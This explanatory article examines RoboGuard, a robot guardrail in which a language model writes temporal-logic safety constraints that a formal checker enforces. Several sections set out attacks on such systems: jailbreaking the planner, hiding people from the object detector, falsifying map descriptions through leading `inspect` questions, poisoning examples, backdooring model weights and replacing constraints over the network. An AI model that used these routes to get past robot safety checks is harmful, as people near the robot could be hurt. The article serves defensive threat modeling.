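# Trusting the language model that turns robot safety rules into formal constraints

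## How written safety rules become checks on a robot's plan

A robot guardrail is software that sits between a robot and the language model that plans its actions, and blocks plans that would break the operator's safety rules. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, can turn a loosely worded request into a list of actions for a robot. They also make mistakes, and people can prompt them to produce harmful plans. With a guardrail, safety does not depend on the planning model alone.

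RoboGuard is a guardrail of this kind. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2026) report that RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3% in their tests. A language model, the planner, turns a user's instruction into a sequence of robot actions. A separate language model, the translator, uses general safety rules and a description of the scene to write formal constraints, which are exact logical statements about what the robot may do in that place. A conventional program, the checker, tests the plan against these constraints.

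The checker is mathematically proven to reject any plan that breaks a constraint. No such proof covers the translator, the language model that turns the written rules into constraints. If the translator leaves out a constraint, the checker can't enforce it, and a dangerous plan can pass every test. The guardrail's protection therefore depends heavily on the language model getting the constraints right.

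### Planning with a list of functions

The planner's developers give the language model a short list of functions that the robot can carry out, each with a name, an argument type and a one-line explanation. The model outputs a series of calls to those functions, and ordinary robotics software then finds a path, avoids obstacles and turns the wheels.

SPINE (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) is the planner that RoboGuard protects in its tests. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4, which plans with eight functions. Among them, `goto` sends the robot to a named region, `map_region` sends it to a region to look for objects, and `inspect` examines one object to answer a particular question. The planner calls `clarify` to ask the user a question and `answer` when it has finished.

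The planner receives a map of the robot's surroundings called a scene graph. Its nodes are regions, which are points the robot can drive to, and objects, such as a chair or a person. An edge between two regions marks a route the robot can take. An edge between an object and a region means the robot can see or reach the object from that region. The map is written in JSON, a common plain-text format for structured data, and the robot's mapping software sends the planner updates as the robot moves.

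Ravichandran and colleagues illustrate the process with a user who needs to cross a river. At the start, the map contains two regions, one of them a dock, and a route between them. It doesn't include a boat, and the user hasn't mentioned one. The planner reasons that people often keep boats near docks, so it calls `map_region` on the dock and then requests another round of planning. The robot drives to the dock, its object detector detects a boat, and the mapping software adds the boat to the graph. The planner then reports the boat to the user.

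SPINE already tests its own plans to some extent. A validation step rejects calls with the wrong type of argument and trips to regions the robot has no route to, and it stops exploration when the robot meets an obstacle. These tests catch plans the robot can't carry out, but they don't check whether a feasible plan would hurt somebody, so a plan to drive up to a pedestrian and stay there can be well formed.

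### Jailbreaks

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get around that training. It can make a chatbot produce objectionable text, such as instructions for making illegal drugs, or make a robot take an objectionable action.

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) was the first demonstration of jailbreak attacks on physical robots. The researchers attacked a self-driving model from NVIDIA, a wheeled Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner, and the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that used GPT-3.5. The robots refused direct harmful requests, but jailbroken versions of the same requests often succeeded in 100% of attempts. The GPT models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current planners. Current planners still have the same architectural weakness, because the attacker writes into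 the same text channel as the legitimate user and the refusal training is part of the model under attack.

Defenses built for chatbots do not transfer well to robots. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, that a command to move forward may be safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A filter for harmful language will find none in `goto(sidewalk_2)`. Whether that call is dangerous depends on who is standing on the sidewalk, so any useful safeguard has to take the scene into account.

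### Why designers cannot write every constraint in advance

People can approve the constraints so that the safety-critical step doesn't depend on a language model. In the system that Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) describe in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, a designer states each constraint in English, a language model converts it into logic, and a person who knows the logic confirms that the formula is right before the robot relies on it. The team relied on an earlier finding that even experts check a formula more easily than they write one. They tried the system on 20 simulated household tasks with five constraints each, for example that the robot must close the fridge if it has opened it.

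A more recent design also fixes its rules offline. In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) protect a simulated four-legged robot with rules such as a ban on galloping over slippery ground. They can write these rules once because they describe the robot's surroundings with a fixed set of readings, including terrain type, slope, distance to obstacles and battery level. The description takes 20 bits, which can represent about a million situations. Before the robot moves, the software can work out how to keep it within the rules in every situation the designers consider possible.

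Both approaches need a vocabulary that the designer knows beforehand, such as a household's fridge or the slope of the ground. A robot like the one in the river example has no fixed vocabulary because its map gains new names as it drives. The designer cannot write a constraint about `sidewalk_2` before the mission because that name does not exist yet. The right constraint also depends on the job. A robot that searches for disaster victims has to approach and examine people, while a service robot in an office should mostly avoid them. A construction-site robot has to work in areas that would be off limits to the other two.

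A designer could still write a template, such as "never drive to a region that has a person in it," and let a simple program fill in the names from each new map. This would work reasonably well for people, as long as the object detector finds them. But templates cover only the hazards the designer foresaw, so they might miss a drill left on the floor or an emergency exit that the map lists only as `doorway_1`.

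RoboGuard uses a language model for grounding, which means applying a general rule to the objects, places and actions of one scene. The designer writes "do not harm anyone," and the model works out what this means on a particular sidewalk. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) presents CORE, a system that takes a similar approach. In CORE, a model that interprets images proposes safe and unsafe regions based on the robot's camera images, and a controller then changes the robot's motion as little as possible while staying within those limits.

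### Writing constraints in temporal logic

RoboGuard's translator writes its constraints in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences. The smallest units of LTL are atomic propositions, which are true or false at each step. In RoboGuard, an atomic proposition combines a robot function with something on the map. For example, `goto(dock_1)` is true only at the steps where the plan calls `goto` with the argument `dock_1`. A handful of operators combine these propositions.

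| Operator | Reading | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬ | not | ¬inspect(person_1) | This step does not inspect the person. |
| G | always | G¬goto(construction_area_1) | No step sends the robot to the construction area. |
| F | eventually | F goto(dock_1) | This step or a later one sends the robot to the dock. |
| → | if, then | goto(doorway_1) → F¬goto(doorway_1) | If this step sends the robot to the doorway, a later step does something else. |
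| ∧ | and | G¬goto(dock_1) ∧ G¬inspect(person_1) | Both constraints hold. |

Gφ holds at a step if φ holds at that step and every later one, and Fφ holds if φ holds at that step or some later one. A plan satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the plan's first step, so most constraints begin with G. Without it, ¬goto(construction_area_1) would only stop the robot from going to the construction area at the first step.

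Putting G in front of an implication makes it a rule that always applies. For example, G(goto(doorway_1) → F¬goto(doorway_1)) means that whenever the robot goes to the doorway, the plan must later move on to something else. RoboGuard's translator writes formulas of this form to keep the robot from blocking exits. In one published example, the translator's explanation of such a formula is that the robot "must leave immediately." The formula is weaker than that, because F puts no limit on how many steps may pass. LTL also counts steps rather than seconds, so a robot that waits in the doorway for ten minutes and then leaves has complied. The translator would need another operator, X ("next"), to require the robot to leave at the next step.

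The two kinds of constraint are also violated in different ways. Rodríguez and Sánchez define a safety formula as one where every violation shows up within a finite number of steps, after which nothing the robot does can repair it. G¬goto(construction_area_1) is a safety formula because a robot that has entered the construction area can't undo that. The doorway rule is not a safety formula because the robot might still leave as long as the plan can continue. The rule can only be checked once it is known where the plan ends.

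### From a formula to an automaton

To test a plan, the checker first converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states. The machine starts in one state, reads the plan one step at a time, and moves from state to state according to a table. The plan satisfies the formula if the machine ends in a state marked as accepting.

The automaton for G¬goto(sidewalk_2) needs two states, "clear" and "violated." It starts in "clear," which is accepting, and stays there unless the plan calls `goto(sidewalk_2)`. That call moves it to "violated," which is not accepting and which it cannot leave, so the checker rejects the plan regardless of any later calls.

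The automaton for the doorway rule also has two states, but this one can return to its first state. A call to `goto(doorway_1)` moves it from "clear" to "in the doorway," and the next call of any other kind moves it back. A plan that finishes by driving into the doorway ends in the second state, so the checker rejects it. However, the automaton tracks only function calls, not the robot's position. If the plan adds a final step in which the robot inspects the door next to it, the automaton returns to "clear" and the plan passes, even though the robot has not moved.

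An automaton is usually written as a tuple (Q, q_init, Σ, δ, F), where Q is the set of states, q_init the starting state, Σ the set of possible inputs, δ the table of moves and F the set of accepting states (not the F that means "eventually"). RoboGuard uses a Büchi automaton, a type designed for sequences that never end. Robot plans end, so RoboGuard runs it as an ordinary finite machine and checks only the last state.

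Checking a plan against a formula involves no judgment or chance, so the same formula and plan always give the same result, even if persuasive text led the planner to that plan.

### RoboGuard step by step

Before the robot is switched on, the designer gives the translator a set of safety rules in plain English. The main experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. The designer also supplies a list of the robot's functions, with short descriptions like those the planner gets, and explains how to read the scene graph.

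Once the robot is running, the translator receives the current scene graph as JSON. The graph and the function list together determine which atomic propositions exist. If the map has two regions and `goto` is the only function, there are two propositions, one for going to each region. The checker can compare a constraint with a plan only because both are built from the same function names and map labels.

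The translator, which was GPT-4o in the experiments, then takes the rules one at a time and writes as many constraints for each as the scene seems to require, with a short reason for each constraint. This is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In their standing instructions, the developers tell the model to cover the rules fully but not to be "too conservative." The rules don't specify how much caution is enough, so the translator has to decide how to keep the robot safe without making it useless. The developers also advise it to keep constraints separate where it can, because long combined formulas are prone to errors.

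RoboGuard joins the results into a single formula:

φ_safe = φ_1 ∧ φ_2 ∧ … ∧ φ_n

Here φ_1 stands for everything the translator wrote for the first rule, and so on up to φ_n for the last. The "and" signs mean that a plan has to satisfy every part. If the translator leaves a part out, the result is still a valid formula, so nothing in it shows the omission.

The checker takes over from there with a short procedure, Algorithm 1 in the RoboGuard paper:

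1. It rewrites the planner's proposed plan as a logical formula, φ_proposed, and then as a sequence of steps w_1, w_2, …, w_T.
2. It converts φ_safe into an automaton and puts the automaton in its starting state.
3. It feeds in the steps one by one.
4. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the checker returns φ_proposed, and the robot may carry out the plan. Otherwise it returns φ_safe.

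The second outcome needs some explanation because φ_safe is a formula, not a plan. If it contains only prohibitions, a robot can satisfy it by staying where it is. Algorithm 1 passes or drops the whole plan, so if one call in a ten-step plan is forbidden, the robot carries out none of the ten steps. RoboGuard therefore doesn't repair a bad plan and keep the good parts, although *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* might suggest this when it describes the goal as a plan that "maximally follows user preferences" while remaining safe.

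Other systems respond more gently. The checker that Yang and colleagues built blocks the offending action and sends the planner an explanation of the violation so the planner can try again. In Rodríguez and Sánchez's design, the software substitutes a corrected action and the robot carries on. RoboGuard's version, though, is easy to reason about, because its output satisfies φ_safe whatever the planner proposes. RoboGuard's developers state this as the design's safety guarantee.

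### One scene from start to finish

A small example, adapted from one of RoboGuard's published outdoor scenes, shows the parts working together. The robot is in a parking lot. A sidewalk runs past it in two stretches, with a bench on the nearer one and a person and a road sign on the farther one. The scene graph looks like this:

```
{
  "regions": [
    {"name": "parking_lot_1", "coordinates": [0, 0]},
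    {"name": "sidewalk_1", "coordinates": [10, 0]},
    {"name": "sidewalk_2", "coordinates": [20, 0]}
  ],
  "objects": [
    {"name": "bench_1", "coordinates": [10, 2]},
    {"name": "person_1", "coordinates": [20, 1]},
    {"name": "road_sign_1", "coordinates": [21, 2]}
  ],
  "region_edges": [
    ["parking_lot_1", "sidewalk_1"],
    ["sidewalk_1", "sidewalk_2"]
  ],
  "object_edges": [
    ["bench_1", "sidewalk_1"],
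    ["person_1", "sidewalk_2"],
    ["road_sign_1", "sidewalk_2"]
  ]
}
```

If the robot has the functions `goto`, `map_region` and `inspect`, this map yields nine atomic propositions: three regions to go to, the same three regions to map, and three objects to inspect.

The translator starts with the rule against harming people. The graph links `person_1` to `sidewalk_2`, and a robot that drives there could hit the person, so the translator writes G¬goto(sidewalk_2). For the privacy rule it writes G¬inspect(person_1). Nothing in the scene looks hazardous, so the third rule adds no constraint. The result is:

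φ_safe = G¬goto(sidewalk_2) ∧ G¬inspect(person_1)

Suppose a user asks for somewhere to sit, and the planner proposes driving to the near stretch of sidewalk and inspecting the bench. Another user has jailbroken the planner and wants an object to push onto the person, so the planner proposes driving to the far stretch and inspecting the road sign.

| User's aim | Step | Call | State after the step |
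|---|---|---|---|
| Find a seat | 1 | goto(sidewalk_1) | clear |
| Find a seat | 2 | inspect(bench_1) | clear |
| Harm the person | 1 | goto(sidewalk_2) | violated |
| Harm the person | 2 | inspect(road_sign_1) | violated |

The checker accepts the plan to find a seat and returns it. It rejects the other plan at its first step and returns φ_safe, so the robot stays in the parking lot even though the jailbreak worked on the planner. The checker did not need to detect the jailbreak, because it never receives the user's words. This also means it would reject the same plan if the request came from a maintenance worker who wanted to know whether the sign was damaged.

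The example also shows that the checker applies formulas literally. According to the published descriptions of SPINE's functions, `map_region(sidewalk_2)` drives the robot to the far stretch of sidewalk, just as `goto(sidewalk_2)` does. In RoboGuard's tests, `inspect(road_sign_1)` does too, because inspecting an object includes traveling to its region. Neither call appears in φ_safe. Unless the software that rewrites the plan as logic adds the implied trip, a plan consisting of either call alone passes the check and still brings the robot to the person. In the published examples, the translator leaves the same kind of gap by constraining `goto` and `inspect` but not `map_region`. `goto` also picks its own path, so if the only way to the bench had led past the person, `goto(sidewalk_1)` would still have satisfied the formula.

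A designer can close gaps like these by writing the propositions in terms of where the robot will be. The gaps arise even when the translator interprets the scene correctly. In the example, it identified the person as the danger and `sidewalk_2` as the place the robot should avoid.

### What "root of trust" means

RoboGuard's developers call the translator the "root-of-trust LLM." The term comes from computer security, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions in its glossary entry *roots of trust*. The shorter one is "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." The longer one describes highly reliable hardware, firmware and software components that perform specific, critical security functions and must be secure by design because they are inherently trusted.

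The standard example is a computer starting up. *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, describes a component, often a chip, that works independently of the system software. It confirms that no malicious code is present before it lets the machine start, which begins a chain of trust where later parts of the system can rely on earlier ones. Nothing checks the component before it runs, so if it is faulty, the later checks may all run correctly without showing that the system can be trusted. An international standard, which the Estonian security glossary AKIT quotes under *root of trust*, defines it as a component that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected."

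The translator holds the same position in RoboGuard, because the checker relies on φ_safe and has no independent way to assess its quality. The translator is harder to make reliable than a boot chip, which engineers can give one narrow job and test thoroughly. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, and nobody can list in advance what it will write for every possible map. However, the translator's mistakes are easier to find than the standard's definition would suggest, because a bad formula is readable text that a person or another program could inspect before the robot moves.

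*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* justifies the name on narrower grounds than NIST's definition, describing the translator as "shielded from malicious prompts." The user's instructions go only to the planner, so an attacker who can only type instructions cannot send text to the model that writes the constraints. This is an advantage over relying on the planner to check its own plans. But it protects the translator from only one source of text. The translator still works from the rules, the function list and a scene graph that the robot builds from whatever it finds around it.

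## Listing what the translator reads and who can change it

Anyone making or checking a claim that the translator is shielded needs a list of everything the translator reads. For each input, the list should record who writes it, when they write it, and whether an outsider can change it.

Security engineers call this kind of exercise threat modeling. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) do this for a ground robot whose planner runs on a provider's servers. They diagram the programs, stored files and data flows, and mark trust boundaries around the parts the operator controls. Then they examine every flow that crosses a boundary, because unverified text and images enter there. The six crossings are the user interface, the link to the hosted language model, an external camera, outside information services, the wireless link to the robot, and the robot's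 contact with its surroundings.

They put the hosted model outside the boundary and treat whatever it returns as potentially unsafe. RoboGuard's designers instead trust their translator, GPT-4o, although it also runs on a provider's servers. The diagram shows only one language model, so anyone designing a RoboGuard-style system has to add the translator separately.

### The user's instruction

Unlike RoboGuard, some systems give the user's instruction to the model that writes the constraints. *SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, sends it to both the translator and the planner. In one example, a user asks a drone to visit all the rooms on two floors, but not to enter the black room before the orange one. The translator writes these conditions in LTL, and software then blocks any step that would break them.

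This works for their purpose, because they define safety as compliance with the user's command. It gives no protection from a user who wants to cause harm, since the formula and the plan come from the same request. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of SELP in *SafePlan* and add a step that screens the request first. A language model picks out the actions, people, objects and location in the request, then judges whether the task breaks the law, violates an organization's policies or could hurt a particular person. The model permits any task it finds no reason to forbid.

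The model then derives conditions from the same request. Before picking up an object, for example, the robot must be at the object's location and must not already be holding it. A second model writes the robot's code, and a language model compares the code with the conditions. The user's words therefore reach the steps SafePlan uses to judge safety, and there is no conventional checker at the end.

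Obi and colleagues tested the screening step on 621 written tasks. GPT-4o accepted 74% of the unsafe tasks without the screen and 6% with it, but the screen also made it reject 39% of the safe ones. The tasks were short requests of the kind a person might make to a robot, so the results measure how well the model recognizes danger and reveal little about text written to mislead the screening model.

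The Safety Chip, the system in which experts approve each formula, sends the designer's constraints to the translator and the user's task to the planner. How much this separation protects the translator depends on who may act as the designer. Yang and colleagues also want the system to accept customized safety instructions at users' request, which would let users write text that the translator reads.

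SELP and the Safety Chip also hide names from the model that writes the formula. In SELP, "Head to Walmart and then CVS" becomes "Head to A and then B." The model writes F(A ∧ F B), and software puts the names back. A misleading place name can't influence the formula at this step, because the model receives only a letter.

RoboGuard can't easily copy this replacement of labels with letters, because its translator has to use labels such as `person_1` to work out which places or objects matter. Users of SELP and designers using the Safety Chip have already specified these.

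Hiding names from the translator also means that another component must match them to objects. In the Safety Chip, software compares each phrase with a database of known objects and picks the closest entry. In the published illustration, "fish" becomes `salmon` and "fridge" becomes `freezer`. Whoever names the database entries can affect which object a constraint protects, so the database belongs on the list too.

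### Rules, function descriptions and examples

RoboGuard's designer writes the safety rules before the mission, so an outsider would need access to the stored files to change them. Even brief access could be enough, because Nagaraja and colleagues warn that corrupted prompts or policies can affect every later planning cycle that loads them. A team can reduce this risk by treating the rule file like program code, having a second person review each change and recording which version each robot loaded.

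The robot's developers write the function descriptions, which may change with any software update. Other companies also write descriptions if they supply them with a gripper or a software add-on. An inaccurate description can cause a bad constraint even without an attacker. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (2025) describes its planner's `inspect` function as "Inspect an object for attributes described in the query." The description doesn't mention that the robot travels to the object's region, so a translator given only this text would have no reason to think that `inspect` could bring the robot close to someone.

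Developers often add worked examples to show a model how to translate. The Safety Chip's published instructions contain about twenty, and one of them is backwards. Its English sentence forbids the robot to go to B if it hasn't picked up A, but the formula is:

¬is_grabbed(A) W agent_at(B)

The operator W ("weak until") means that the left side must stay true until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. The formula forbids the robot from picking up A until it reaches B. The next example in the list uses the correct version, ¬agent_at(B) W is_grabbed(A), for a sentence with the same meaning. The experts who approve the finished formulas could catch a mistake that this example caused. RoboGuard has no such approval step, so a similar mistake in its instructions could go straight into φ_safe.

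An attacker could also plant bad examples. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers poisoned a few of the examples in a model's instructions. The model then wrote defective robot programs or plans when particular text or visual conditions appeared. The researchers didn't have to change the model, so the examples need the same protection as the rules.

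### The map

Many more components write to the scene graph. In SPINE, the planner that RoboGuard protects, one program finds open ground and creates the regions. An object detector adds and labels the objects, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, adds descriptions. Besides its name and coordinates, a node can hold free text, such as a note that a region is in a busy parking lot.

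Notes based on what the camera sees can help the translator, which might write a stricter constraint for a region with heavy traffic. They also let a stranger influence the constraints by changing the scene, for example by putting written text in it. The stranger doesn't need an account on the system or access to its network.

Part of the map may be older than the mission. Ravichandran and colleagues let SPINE start with a map from satellite images, a drone or an earlier mission. In their outdoor experiments, the starting map came from outdated or obstructed satellite images and was partly wrong. The planner can correct the map as the robot explores, but the translator may have to write constraints before that happens. If the robot saves its map, a false description from one mission can also reach the translator in the next.

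The planner can also affect the map. SPINE's original function list includes `set_labels`, which sets what the object detector looks for. In the river example, the planner uses it to look for boats. If the detector looked only for boats, a person on the dock would never appear in the graph, and the translator couldn't write a constraint about them. A user who had jailbroken the planner might be able to hide people from the translator without sending it any text.

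This possibility follows from the published interface and depends on the version. *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* doesn't list `set_labels` among the functions. Where the function exists, a designer can keep a fixed set of safety labels, such as people and vehicles, and let the planner add other labels but not remove these.

Liu and colleagues distinguish false facts from malicious instructions. A false position or description contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands may miss it. If the map lists a person as a statue, the translator could follow every rule correctly and still write the wrong constraint. They also point out that a flawless plan verifier gives false assurance if someone has forged the map it uses. Of the 58 attack studies they collected up to August 2026, only four cover this kind of information about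 the robot's world. They caution that such counts measure researchers' attention, so a low number doesn't mean the risk is low.

### From the user to the translator through `inspect`

A user's words may also reach RoboGuard's translator through the map. In the published function list, `inspect` takes an object and a free-text question, which goes to a vision-language model. Ravichandran and colleagues give the answer to such a question as an example of the information that a node can hold. Together, these two features create a possible route:

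1. The user persuades the planner to inspect an object and to ask a question that the user has shaped.
2. The checker tests the call but not the question, which is not part of any atomic proposition. If φ_safe allows the robot to inspect the bench, any question about the bench passes.
3. The vision-language model answers. A leading question may produce a false description or an answer that repeats part of the question.
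4. The mapping software stores the answer as a description in the scene graph.
5. The translator reads the updated graph and writes the constraints for the next plan.

In the parking-lot example, φ_safe contains G¬inspect(person_1), so the checker would reject a question about the person. It would allow a question about the bench, and the answer might include a false claim about who is on the sidewalk. If the translator treated that claim as true, it could leave out the constraint on `sidewalk_2`.

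This route is an inference from the interface, not a demonstrated attack. It works only if the translator's copy of the graph includes the stored answers and the translator runs again after the update. The vision-language model would also have to give the answer the attacker wanted, and the translator would have to give that answer more weight than the `person_1` label. A designer can check the first two conditions by reading the code and logs, but checking the last two requires experiments with the models in use.

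The simplest way to close the route is to remove answers to the planner's questions from the translator's copy of the map. The translator would then miss some real hazards, such as a chemical spill that the robot detected only during an inspection. Alternatively, the designer could write a fixed set of safety questions for the vision-language model and give the translator only the answers to those questions. This would keep the user's wording out, although the camera image could still mislead the model.

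### The model and the connection to it

All of these inputs pass through the translator's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. Someone who can influence the training may be able to install a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a particular input called a trigger. Liu and colleagues describe BALD, an attack that uses words, scenarios and pieces of knowledge as triggers. The robot's language model plans normally until a trigger appears, then produces the plan the attacker wants.

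Ordinary tests may not find a backdoor, because attackers design it to leave normal performance intact. Further training may not remove it either. Liu and colleagues cite INFUSE, an attack whose backdoor persists when another team fine-tunes the model (trains it further) for its own task. Harmless-looking commands or features of the surroundings can trigger backdoors in fine-tuned planners, according to a survey by Huang and colleagues.

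None of this evidence directly concerns a model that translates rules into formal logic. The backdoor attacks that Liu and colleagues discuss target planners, perception models, and models that turn images and instructions straight into movement. The closest case is the attack with poisoned examples, because the model it targeted wrote programs. A translator could plausibly learn similar behavior, such as leaving out one constraint whenever a certain label is on the map.

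The risk from training data depends partly on who trains the translator. An operator who rents GPT-4o can't inspect its training data and has to trust the provider. SELP's developers made their own data, so they can examine it, but several steps could introduce errors. A program generates LTL formulas and turns them into stiff English, which GPT-3.5 rewrites to sound natural. If a rewrite changes the meaning, the translator learns to pair that sentence with the wrong formula. The inventory for such a translator should include the program and GPT-3.5 as writers of the training data.

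A hosted model can also change after testing, even without an attack. A provider may update the model behind a general name or retire an old version. Yang and colleagues identify their model by its dated name, gpt-4-0613, so it's clear what they tested. An operator can ask for a dated version and regularly rerun the translator on saved maps whose formulas experts have already approved. A sudden difference in the results would reveal a general change in the model. The reruns probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless one of the saved maps happened to contain the trigger.

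An attacker could also exploit the connection to a hosted model. Nagaraja and colleagues describe how someone on the network could alter the text sent to the model or the answer it returns. The attacker could also redirect the robot's software to a fake server by corrupting its address lookups or the certificates that prove a server's identity. The answer in their design is a plan, but in RoboGuard the translator's answer becomes φ_safe. An attacker could therefore replace the constraints without misleading any model, and the checker would enforce the replacement.

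Encrypted connections make this difficult as long as the software verifies the server's certificate, because the attacker would then need a false certificate that the software accepts or control of a computer at one end. Nagaraja and colleagues reached their conclusions by analyzing a design and did not run these attacks on a robot. Liu and colleagues collected 58 studies on attacks and 61 on defenses. Six of the attack studies and two of the defense studies cover robot networks, communication software and external services.

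Some providers also let a hosted model look things up while it prepares an answer. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that the robot's operator may have no record of what the model retrieved, so an outside page could supply false information or instructions without the operator noticing. A translator that already has its rules, functions and map shouldn't need this feature, and the operator can switch it off.

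If the translator runs on the robot, it doesn't need a network connection, and the provider can't update it unannounced. The operator then has to protect the weights file, and the robot's computer may only have room for a smaller model.

### The completed inventory

This inventory is for a RoboGuard-style system that uses SPINE's map. A designer would need to check each entry against their own software, especially those that depend on what the planner can do.

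| Input | Who writes it, and when | Can an outsider reach it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | The user, during the mission | Not directly in RoboGuard; yes in SELP and SafePlan | The published designs |
| Safety rules | The designer, before the mission | Only with access to the stored files | Threat analysis by Nagaraja and colleagues |
| Function descriptions | The developers and their suppliers, with each software release | Through a supplier or the stored files | An incomplete published description of `inspect`; no attack test |
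| Worked examples, if any | The developers, before the mission | Only with access to the stored files | A backwards example in the Safety Chip; an attack on program-writing models in Liu and colleagues |
| Names and positions on the map | The mapping software and object detector, throughout the mission | Yes, by changing the surroundings | Four of 58 attack studies in Liu and colleagues cover world information |
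| Object detector's labels | The designer or the planner, before or during the mission | Possibly, through a jailbroken planner | Inference from SPINE's function list |
| Free-text descriptions on the map | The vision-language model, throughout the mission | Yes, through the surroundings; possibly through `inspect` | SPINE's interface; the `inspect` route is an inference |
| Starting map | Suppliers of satellite or drone data, or an earlier mission | Depends on who supplies and stores it | Ravichandran and colleagues used a partly incorrect map |
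| Translator's weights | The provider or the team that fine-tunes the model, before use and at each update | Possibly, through training data or model files | Backdoors in planners and other robot models; none of these tests used a translator to formal logic |
| Connection to the hosted model | The operator's software and the provider, at every request | Yes, if the attacker defeats encryption or controls one end | Threat analysis by Nagaraja and colleagues, without an experiment |
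| Material the hosted model looks up | Outside websites and services, during a request | Yes, if the feature is on | Threat analysis by Nagaraja and colleagues, without an experiment |

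## Working out what the guarantee covers when the formula is wrong

RoboGuard's developers prove in Theorem III.2 of their paper that the output of Algorithm 1 satisfies φ_safe, the formula the translator wrote, whatever plan the planner proposes. They add that the robot's safety depends on φ_safe matching the designer's understanding of what is safe. When the two don't match, some errors only make the robot less useful, while others let it carry out plans the designer would have rejected.

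### The proof and its two cases

The proof covers Algorithm 1's two possible outputs. If the checker returns the proposed plan, the automaton has accepted it, so the plan satisfies φ_safe. If the checker returns φ_safe, a robot that obeys the formula satisfies it by definition. Neither case depends on how the planner behaves, so the conclusion holds even if an attacker controls the planner completely.

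The second case is weaker than it looks because the checker returns a formula without showing that any plan satisfies it. This is harmless if φ_safe contains only prohibitions, but not if φ_safe also requires the robot to act or if its parts contradict each other.

The proof relies on a method for robots with conflicting instructions from *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013). The designer gives each formula a reward, and an algorithm searches a model of the robot's possible movements for the behavior with the largest total reward. With suitable rewards, the search never gives up a more important formula to satisfy less important ones. For example, if φ_safe is worth 2 and the user's plan is worth 1, the search gives φ_safe priority over the plan.

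This search, if used unchanged, would fail badly when φ_safe is contradictory, because no behavior could earn the 2 points for safety. The best possible total would be 1, which the robot would earn by carrying out the user's plan. Algorithm 1 avoids this because it never accepts a plan that breaks φ_safe.

The theorem covers only the list of function calls, not what happens afterward. If a person walks onto `sidewalk_1` after the check, an approved plan to drive there still satisfies φ_safe. Rodríguez and Sánchez's guarantee for their four-legged robot is broader in this respect, because it holds for any sequence of proposed actions and any behavior of the surroundings that their model includes. It is still relative to the formulas the designers wrote. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety research on robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) call such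 evidence "specification-relative." It can show that a plan agrees with the written rules, but only as far as the verifier can observe and formalize the scene.

### What "always" means for a plan that ends

The proof's description of the formulas as co-safe is wrong for most of the constraints in φ_safe under the usual definition. A formula is co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it does so within a finite number of steps, whatever comes later. F goto(dock_1) is co-safe because once the robot has gone to `dock_1`, nothing it does later can make the formula false. G¬goto(sidewalk_2) is a safety formula but is not co-safe, because however long the robot has stayed away from `sidewalk_2`, it could still go there at the next step.

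The problem arises because standard LTL describes sequences that never end, while a robot's plan has a last step. Tůmová and colleagues define their formulas over infinite sequences, and their Büchi automata accept a sequence if it visits accepting states infinitely often. The argument therefore needs a version of LTL for finite sequences, usually called LTLf. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, sets out both versions. Gφ requires φ at every step forever in standard LTL, but only through the last step in LTLf. Under LTLf, a plan that ends without visiting `sidewalk_2` satisfies the ban, and the theorem no longer requires co-safety.

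One could instead keep standard LTL and treat the robot as idle forever after the plan ends. This gives the same results for simple bans, but not for the doorway rule, G(goto(doorway_1) → F¬goto(doorway_1)). The added idle steps satisfy ¬goto(doorway_1), so a plan that finishes in the doorway passes. Under LTLf that plan fails, as the designer would want.

The software has to use the same definition. RoboGuard's checker uses Spot, an open-source library whose LTL operators and automata assume infinite sequences. Spot's guide, *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics*, describes a workaround that adds a proposition called `alive`, which starts true and eventually becomes false for good. Spot then rewrites the formula so that the plan must satisfy it while `alive` is true. Duret-Lutz, one of Spot's developers, reports that the library recently gained direct support for LTLf.

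A developer who skips this step and runs an infinite-sequence automaton on a finite plan will usually get the right answer for simple bans. For other formulas, the answer can depend on how the software built the automaton. For example, a stricter doorway rule, G(goto(doorway_1) → X¬goto(doorway_1)), requires the robot to leave at the next step. Its automaton has a "clear" state and a "must leave" state. Any infinite sequence that obeys the rule returns from "must leave" to "clear," so it makes no difference whether "must leave" is an accepting state. But if a finite plan ends in the doorway, the checker accepts it only if "must leave" is an accepting state.

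LTLf also has two versions of X, "next," which differ at the last step. Greenman and colleagues use a strong X, which is false there because no next step exists. Spot's plain X is weak, so it is true there, and developers must write X[!] for the strong version. A plan that ends in the doorway breaks the stricter rule if X is strong but satisfies it if X is weak. A language model that has learned one convention could write faulty formulas for a checker that uses the other.

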